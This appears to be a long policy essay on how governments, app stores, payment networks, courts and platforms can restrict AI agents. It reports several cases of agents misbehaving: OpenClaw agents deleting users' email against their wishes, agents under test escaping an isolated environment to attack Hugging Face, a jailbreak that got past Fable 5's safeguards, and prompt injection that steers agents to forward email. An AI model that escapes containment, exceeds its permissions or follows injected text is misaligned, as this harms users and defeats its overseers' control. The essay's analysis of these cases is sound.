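Until now, a developer removed from Google Play could still distribute the same app elsewhere, and Google's main remedy was to flag the app as harmful on each phone. Under the new rule, Google can cancel the developer's registration, which stops most people from installing that developer's apps from any source. A government that wanted an agent off Android phones could ask Google alone to do this to the agent's developer.

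Google justifies the check with its finding that sideloading from the internet exposes users to more than 50 times as much malware as Google Play does. That is a good reason to know who publishes an app, but it has less bearing on an honest agent that some government dislikes. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, has said the requirement could end its work, because it distributes apps written by many volunteers and cannot register on their behalf.

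Users can get around the check by completing the one-day waiting procedure, or by connecting the phone to a computer and installing the app with Google's developer tools. So the check probably reduces substitution a good deal among casual users but hardly at all among technical users.

### OpenClaw, an agent outside the phone

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under an earlier name, and it spread quickly in early 2026. It can run commands, edit files and operate a browser. Users send it instructions through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It plans its work with either a hosted model or an open-weight model on the user's machine.

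Someone with an iPhone can therefore direct a capable agent through a messaging app without installing the agent on the phone. Apple sees only the messaging app, which it approved years ago. Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 does not apply to the agent because it never passes through the App Store, and Google's developer check does not apply because the agent does not run on Android.

The risks that Apple cites are real in OpenClaw's case. Agents have deleted some users' email against their wishes. OpenClaw also lets people add "skills", which are instructions and code written by others. In early 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills in the main public collection, which no reviewer had checked beforehand, and found that 341 of them, or about 12 per cent, were malicious.

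Restrictions on OpenClaw have come mainly from employers. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install it on office computers. A district of Shenzhen was meanwhile proposing subsidies for businesses that built on OpenClaw, so officials seem to have been worried about sensitive workplaces rather than agents in general. WIRED reported in February that Meta and other technology companies had told staff to keep OpenClaw off work machines. The South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot also restricted it.

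An employer can enforce such a rule because it administers the computers, can check what is on them and can discipline people who ignore the rule, but nobody has these powers over a computer at home.

The model provider comes closest to being able to block OpenClaw. In April Anthropic stopped letting customers use ordinary Claude subscriptions through the agent, though they could continue if they paid separately for the usage. This was a commercial decision, but it showed that the provider could recognise at least some of the traffic and treat it differently. A user who loses one provider can switch to another by changing a setting, so an effective block would require every major provider to refuse the agent. Even then, people with good enough hardware could still run an open-weight model.

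### The order to open Android

The European Commission wants to limit phone makers' freedom to refuse agents. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google must give competitors the same access to Android features that its own services have. The Commission proposed detailed measures for AI services in April 2026 and adopted a binding version on 16 July. Android matters to rival AI companies because about 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

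The order covers 11 features. Some let the user summon an assistant, for example with a spoken phrase. Others let the assistant see what is on the screen, act in other apps, or use the phone's hardware to run a model. Google must open them free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and the user must consent before an assistant gets access. Most measures are due with the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once.

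However, Google may limit five of the features to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. These features include App Functions, screen control and access to data that apps store on the phone, which agents need most. Google must publish final terms and begin accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this hands Google back much of the control the Commission set out to remove. Google writes the criteria within broad limits, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and names the body that hears appeals. It may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. One criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for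 the Commission to check than whether a software interface works.

The article also finds the order hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which held that a gatekeeper may not choose which outside companies benefit. It suggests that the Commission sees agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That distinction seems reasonable, since a faulty agent, unlike faulty headphones, could send email or order goods. The added risk justifies testing agents, but it doesn't explain why Google should have such a large role in testing its competitors.

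Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the order, arguing that the Commission's demands would weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Digital Policy Alert gives the case number as T-639/26. An appeal does not by itself suspend the order.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

A similar dispute concerns WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface that businesses use to message customers on WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026 a company could no longer use the interface to offer a general-purpose AI assistant, although a shop could still use AI to answer questions about orders. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their assistants, while Meta's own assistant stayed. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

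Meta said the chatbots had put a heavy load on a system it had built for other purposes. Competition authorities saw a dominant company excluding its rivals. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken EU competition rules, and said it intended to impose interim measures.

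In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if their providers paid a fee per message. A fee can exclude a service almost as effectively as a ban. At an illustrative five cents a message, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the provider about €15 a month, which would be hard to recover if the chatbot were free.

Former users could still open ChatGPT in its own app or a browser, so the ban probably affected which assistant people used more than whether they used one. The ban would have a greater effect on an agent that answers the user's WhatsApp messages, because no other app could give it access to those conversations.

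### Security and competition

One argument for closed access is that the more an agent can reach, the more damage an attacker can do by manipulating it. An assistant that reads the screen can see private messages and bank balances, and one that can also tap buttons could send messages or move money. Models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read while working. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, for instance by hiding text on a web page that tells the agent to forward the user's email.

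EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, objects that the Commission's planned measures were designed for conversational assistants and offer no way to revise access rights as those assistants become agents that act without continuous supervision. The briefing proposes opening ordinary app-level access to everyone but requiring certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system.

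Most people carry one phone, and a rival agent can reach them on it only through the phone's operating system. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics institute, therefore argues that to compete, rivals need access equivalent to that of the operating system's owner. It favours rules set in advance because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, and by then people may have settled on whichever assistant came with the phone.

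Prompt injection threatens Gemini as well as its competitors, so it can justify conditions that every agent must meet, but not exclusive access for Google's. Each additional company with deep access might be careless or dishonest, and a user tapping "allow" cannot judge that. The best-supported arrangement would be broad access with a demanding security test, run by someone who does not sell a competing agent. EPICENTER's proposal is closer to this than its hostility to the Commission suggests.

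Access rules do much less to stop an agent that breaks in. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. They exploited vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, so a permission screen or a list of approved agents would not have stopped them.

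### A US register of agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited that attack when he introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, but the bill concerns consumer agents for shopping, managing accounts and similar tasks. It would give people the right to appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms, which would have to provide an interface for it on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, describes this interface as a separate "door" for agents, with its own security requirements. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

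An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use that access. In return, the agent would owe its user duties that no contract could waive. It could not act against the user's interests or use their data for advertising. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these duties.

The discussion draft that Warner released in June, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows how the scheme might work in detail:

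- It covered platforms with more than 50 million US customers in any month of the previous year, including social networks, shops, personal finance services and AI services.
- The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they complied. It or an approved certification body then had 180 days to evaluate the registration.
- A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, or one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity.
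- A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds had to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC.
- A platform could charge for heavy use, but only in reasonable proportion to its cost, complexity and risk.

These procedures are better than nearly all those available to app developers and online sellers in the cases so far. Under them, Anything's founders, for example, could have required a written explanation and asked an outside body to overrule the decision. The limit on fees would also let a chatbot company contest charges like WhatsApp's.

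A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) mentions "This Is Your Digital Life", a quiz app that collected Facebook users' data through an official Facebook interface. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, later used that data. The example explains why Warner, who wants open interfaces, also wants to vet the companies that use them.

### When registration becomes restriction

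As drafted, a provider that lost its registration would lose its guaranteed access to large platforms but could still sell its agent, so the register is not a licence to operate one. CyberScoop, writing about the June draft, notes that the FTC could remove violators from its list but could not bar platforms from dealing with them. The grounds for removal concern how an agent treats its user, not how capable the model is or who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* treats the draft as consumer protection for online commerce.

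Yet the scheme would give platforms most of what they need to restrict access, including a standard way to recognise an agent and look up its provider's status. The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, to find or develop this method. The draft only permits platforms to refuse unregistered agents, but Congress could later require them to do so and let the FTC deny registration to models above some level of capability.

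Part of this could happen without a new law. The June draft let the FTC limit what agents may do in particular commercial settings, based on the risks to privacy, financial security and personal safety. The FTC could use that power only to require confirmation before a bank transfer, or broadly enough to keep most agents out of banking. The draft left the deregistration procedure to FTC rules, so a provider could not know in advance what kind of hearing it would get.

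The rules would burden small providers first. The draft counted anyone who runs an agent solely for their own use as a provider. Someone who used OpenClaw to manage a shopping account through the official interface would therefore have to register with a federal agency and meet the same duties of care and record-keeping as OpenAI. Certification would add to the costs of compliance, which large companies can absorb. An exemption for personal use would solve much of this problem, but anyone trying to avoid registration would claim it.

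The main limit on such a restriction is that an agent can instead control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill does not deal with this case. A deregistered agent could use this method wherever the platform failed to detect it. Platforms could respond by requiring proof that a person is at the keyboard, but this would burden everyone else who uses the site, including people who rely on accessibility software to press its buttons.

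## Agents that buy: card networks, merchants and stablecoins

If a shop cannot tell an agent from its user, the agent can also spend the user's money. Payment companies can therefore decline either the user's payment for the agent or a purchase the agent attempts. Only declining the payment for the agent could keep a person from getting it at all. AI companies already use payment details to exclude customers in countries they do not serve.

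### What a card reveals about its owner

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China or Russia. A paying customer has to give a card number and a billing address. The first six to eight digits of the card number identify the bank that issued it, and so usually the country. In some countries, including the United States, the payment processor can also ask the bank whether the address matches its records. The provider can then refuse a customer from an unlisted country before answering any requests.

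These details show where someone banks, not their nationality. A Chinese student in Boston with a US bank account passes the check, while an American who banks in Hong Kong may fail it. Company ownership is just as hard to see. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms in unsupported countries, but a Singapore subsidiary of such a firm can have a local card and address.

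Resellers are the main way around these restrictions. Sellers on Chinese marketplaces offer subscriptions that they pay for with foreign cards, and proxy services resell access to models through their own accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one proxy service had run more than 20,000 such accounts at once. These figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, so they can't be used to work out how many it missed. They show that an acceptable card proves little about who is using the account. People can also open an app store account in another country and pay with gift cards, so the AI company never sees a bank card.

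Payment checks also miss anyone who uses a free agent or an open-weight model. Perplexity made its Comet browser, including its agent, free to everyone in October 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that month that only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's regular users paid. But providers tend to keep their most capable agents for subscribers, so a payment check covers a larger share of the use that worries governments than of use overall.

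### One purchase under a card network's rules

The card networks have built systems that let an agent pay openly as an agent. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. Under Visa's system, buying a pair of running shoes could go like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with Visa, which vets it and lists the provider's public key, a code that others can use to check its digital signatures.
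2. The user adds a card. The bank confirms the user's identity, and Visa issues a token, a substitute card number for that agent to use.
3. The user sets the terms, such as one pair of shoes for under $120 by Friday, and confirms them with a fingerprint or face scan.
4. The agent visits the shop and signs its requests. The shop checks the signature against the listed key. The signature is valid only for that site and only for a few minutes, so a thief cannot reuse it elsewhere.
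5. The agent pays with the token. Visa compares the purchase with the user's terms, and the payment then travels to the bank like any other card payment.
6. The user or the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card, and Visa can remove the provider's key.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on the third step. The user signs a "mandate", a tamper-evident record of what the agent may do. If the user is present at checkout, the mandate lists the goods and the final price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the mandate lists the limits on the purchase instead. A bank could use this record to settle who pays when an agent orders the wrong item. AP2 also works with payment methods other than cards.

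| Party | Can verify | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The provider is registered and its key signed the request | What the user asked for beyond the signed terms |
| Card network | The token is valid and the purchase fits the limits | How the agent chose this item |
| Card issuer | The cardholder approved the agent's use of the card | What the agent does when it isn't paying |
| Agent's provider | Which model it runs and what the user typed | Whether the user has been honest about the purpose |

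The shop, the network and the bank cannot verify which model runs the agent. The signature proves that the sender holds a key, but a provider can replace the model and keep the key, so these checks cannot enforce a rule based on capability. The checks also do not detect manipulation that stays within the limits. If a prompt injection steers the agent to a worthless $110 pair of shoes, every signature is still valid.

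A licence rule would fit these systems much better. If a government withdrew a provider's licence, Visa could remove the provider's key, and every shop that checked keys would notice at once. But Visa or Mastercard could also remove a key for their own reasons, and sellers have little recourse when a network decides that they harm its brand, as game developers on Steam found out.

There does not seem to be a reliable public count of how many people shop this way as of late 2026. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases, which is the scale of a pilot. Mastercard planned to open Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by the end of that year, but eligibility doesn't show how many of them use it. Meanwhile, the best-known agents have been shopping without merchants' agreement, which has led to a lawsuit.

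### Amazon v. Perplexity: the claims

Comet is a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on request. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The browser itself contacts Amazon from the user's computer. The Assistant can complete an order if the user is logged in. Perplexity said in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that login details stay on the device.

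On 31 October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The complaint called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

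Amazon also complained about security, citing press reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, and that Comet had followed a phishing email to a fake site and asked its user for bank details, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It also said the agent did not reliably find customers the best price. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs", according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

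A shop has good reason to worry about software that can be tricked while logged in to a customer's account. But Amazon also has commercial interests to protect. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. It has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, but it does not object to all agents, since it has tested one of its own, Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites.

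### The rulings

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The deciding issue so far has been who accessed the computer.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found that Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts in one place with their consent, but the court held it liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

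The injunction never took effect because the appeals court paused it (Ballard Spahr, 2026). According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That comparison would have favoured Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, and neither amounts to entering Amazon's servers. The California claim failed for the same reason. The court was also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).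 It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Saying that the user is the one who accesses the site is a little strained when Perplexity's servers determine each click. But the alternative has worse consequences, because any website could then make every later visit by an agent a possible crime just by sending a letter refusing access.

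The court limited its ruling to "access" under these laws and to the record before it, and left other claims open, including tort claims. It noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, who under the ruling are the ones accessing Amazon and who have agreed to those terms. He also expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do behind the scenes, and to hold them responsible if they exceed a limit that no one has yet defined.

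Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If the evidence showed that those servers contacted Amazon directly, the August ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

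### Muse runs somewhere else

The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Customers who used Muse to shop there saw a pop-up about an unauthorised agent violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to exclude its shop from Muse, and Meta had declined. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta can store a password without giving the model access to it.

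Unlike Comet, Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Because Muse visits Amazon from Meta's computers, a court might well decide that Meta is accessing the site. Traffic from a data centre is also easier to recognise than traffic from a browser on a home connection, which may be why Amazon could block Muse within days of its launch. Shops will probably find cloud agents easier to keep out, which gives developers a reason to run their agents on customers' own machines.

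### Is there a right to delegate?

Perplexity argues that people have always been free to get help with their errands. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which it says work openly and leave restaurants free to refuse.

Neither a delivery app nor a hired assistant is a close match for Comet. A delivery app is a business that wants to resell a restaurant's food to its own customers, whereas Comet uses an account its user already has. A hired assistant serves only one household, but a flaw in an agent can affect millions of accounts at once.

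*Delegation Rights* tries to define what a user could reasonably claim. The right it proposes is revocable, and the agent acts in the user's name, does nothing the user could not do by hand, and gains no right to defeat security checks. The paper models three ways of assigning control:

- If the platform decides, it can cut off an agent after the user and developer have spent time and money adapting it to the site. They expect this and invest too little.
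- If the user decides, that problem shrinks, but the developer doesn't bear all the harm a careless agent does to the platform and to other people, so it spends too little on safety.
- If certification decides, the platform must admit an agent that meets a verifiable standard and may refuse any other.

The third arrangement does best in the paper's simulations, but these use assumed values and do not estimate any real dispute. In the model, user control does better where agents add a lot of value, and platform control does better where other people's privacy is at stake, as on a social network. By that reasoning, Amazon has a weaker claim to a veto than Facebook would, because a shopping account contains less information about third parties. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act takes a similar approach but uses registration instead of a certificate.

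A protected right to delegate would limit private refusals like Amazon's, but like Warner's register it could also make public restrictions easier to apply.

### Paying with the owner's own card

An agent can spend money without a special token by typing in its owner's card number, or by logging in to a shop that has the card on file and placing an order. The bank sees an ordinary online purchase by a customer it knows.

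Banks can interrupt such a purchase by sending a one-time code or asking the customer to approve the payment in the bank's app. This helps against a thief or an agent that has made a mistake, because the customer can refuse. It doesn't enforce a rule against agents, because a customer who wants the purchase will approve it. A bank could look for purchases that seem automated, but this would also flag people whose browsers fill in forms for them.

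Removing a provider's key under Visa's or Mastercard's system closes only the official route. It could still have some effect if shops could recognise unregistered agents and began to refuse them. The provider's customers would also lose whatever help the official route gives them in a dispute. These losses may be serious for a mass-market company, but they would matter little to someone running OpenClaw at home with a saved card.

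### Stablecoins and x402

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, released a method for paying with stablecoins over the web in May 2025. It is called x402, after the web's long-unused error code for "payment required", and works as follows:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a search result or a data file.
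2. The site replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the payment attached.
4. The site, or a company called a facilitator that works for it, checks the payment and records it on a blockchain. The site then sends the file.

The agent needs no card and no account with the seller. Very small payments also become practical. A US seller commonly pays about 30 cents plus a percentage on each online card payment, so it would lose money by charging one cent for a search that way.

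*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at several universities and crypto firms, describes agent payments as a promising use of crypto because fees are low and agents can avoid a financial system that expects a human owner behind every account. But it also says that crypto "lacks significant traction in the payments sector" and that its supporters have not yet shown, with numbers, that it serves agents better than the alternatives. These doubts are more credible because many of the survey's contributors work in crypto.

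Transaction counts are a poor guide to x402's use. A program that pays its own owner one cent a thousand times a day would record 365,000 payments in a year, worth $3,650 in total, without involving a customer. Any volume figure would have to exclude such payments to show demand.

Stablecoins have intermediaries too. Most people get them from an exchange that checks identity documents. Coinbase's facilitator screens payments against sanctions lists, although a seller can use another facilitator or run one. The issuer can also freeze coins at an address. Circle, which issues USDC, did this to sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses in 2022. None of these intermediaries can tell from an address that an agent controls it, and a new address takes seconds to create. Freezing works best against a known address with a large balance, which an agent paying a few cents at a time doesn't need.

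For now, the greater limit is what an agent can buy. Few ordinary shops take stablecoins directly, so x402 mostly suits digital goods such as data, computing time and access to other software. An agent would need these same goods to keep itself running. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems, and call for research into which threats are realistic. If an agent could earn stablecoins and rent its own servers, a bank could not stop it by refusing a subscription payment, but the agent would still depend on companies willing to host it.

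### Harm without a purchase

Payment controls can help when the purchase itself is harmful. An agent might use stolen cards, buy up concert tickets for resale, or order laboratory supplies for someone who should not have them. In the case of laboratory supplies, though, the seller usually knows more about the danger than the bank does.

Many of the uses that worry governments most involve no purchase. An agent doesn't have to pay anyone to search a network for weaknesses, write and send fraudulent emails, collect personal information about a target or harass someone from dozens of accounts. In a fraud, the victim pays the criminal, so limits on the agent's spending don't prevent it. A card network would have had no payment to decline when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

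Anthropic described another such case in November 2025. A group that it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The agent carried out most of the operation itself, largely with freely available hacking tools. Anthropic noticed the pattern in the group's requests and closed the group's accounts.

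## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts in 2025 because Claude is a hosted model. Hosting also let the US government take two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide in one evening in June 2026. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so everyone lost access.

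### Three days after the launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

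At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

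That night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer and left its older models running. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and had used it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, as relayed in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that older models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit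 in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. But according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no technical evidence to check them against.

### Back by list, then for everyone

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

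Anthropic could apply the new rule easily, because it only had to compare customers' names with a list. The rule also had little to do with nationality, since a French engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5 and an American working alone could not. This fits Transformer's earlier argument, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that officials meant the original order to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down.

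Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. The versions sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists what Anthropic had promised in return, including reporting malicious use and cooperating with the government on future releases. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

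Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company says the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some overblocking continued after the order ended.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but has never issued one nearly this broad.

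US export rules also cover some transfers inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in Boston, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Whether the June order was lawful depends largely on what Anthropic was supposedly releasing. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the numbers that make up the model, and they fit the rules best. But users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
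- **The answers.** The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. A recipe or a business letter would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This covers everything the order did, but it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from the department's export bureau, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have that power.

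Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it millions of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. An expert can do that with a lot of work, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive because an ordinary user who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet gets even less of the technology than someone who has a program's object code.

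In the letter, Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that worry doesn't explain a licence requirement for Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the order was withdrawn a week later, which may keep the courts from settling the question.

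### What a phone or a bank could have supplied

Anthropic could carry out the shutdown without an app store or a bank. In the earlier formula, both *c* and *d* were close to 1, because every request for either model went to a server that no longer answered it. The effect therefore depended mainly on *s*. Someone who used Fable 5 for office work could switch to an older Claude model or GPT-5.5 the same evening, but someone who wanted Mythos 5's full hacking ability had no obvious replacement. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a block mostly stops casual users.

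Other companies might have helped Anthropic apply the order only to foreigners. ISACA, an association for information-security professionals, observes that restricting access by place is technically simpler than restricting it by nationality. The order's wording made the task even harder. The export rules' definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents, so a French citizen with a US green card could have kept using the models.

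| Signal | What it shows | Whom it would misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection or store country | Where the user or account appears to be | Americans abroad, foreign students in the US |
| Payment card | Where the user banks | The same groups; it is also missing for free users |
| Age signal | An age band | Everyone, since it says nothing about nationality |
| US passport stored on a phone | US citizenship | Citizens without a passport, green-card holders |
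| Document check by the provider | Citizenship or immigration status | People without papers to hand, anyone sharing an account |

The least intrusive workable design would probably have the operating system check a document once and send the provider only "permitted" or "not permitted". This resembles the cryptographic age checks that Georgetown's brief recommended. But an age check reveals that somebody is an adult, while a refusal here would reveal that somebody is probably a foreigner without permanent residence. Many people have good reason not to share that with every app that requires the check. Apple or Google would also have to handle immigration documents, which neither needs in order to sell apps.

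If Anthropic checked identity documents itself, it could link a user's passport to what they had typed. It was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Verified users could still lend or sell their accounts, as proxy services had done with thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts.

A business with many users behind one account would have had to check its users on Anthropic's behalf. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for this purpose, but these could not have been ready on the night of 12 June.

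### GPT-5.6 and the charge of unwritten licensing

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the staggered release, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers individually. One way to access the model was through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

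No published order required any of this. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It also says that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. After further government testing, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

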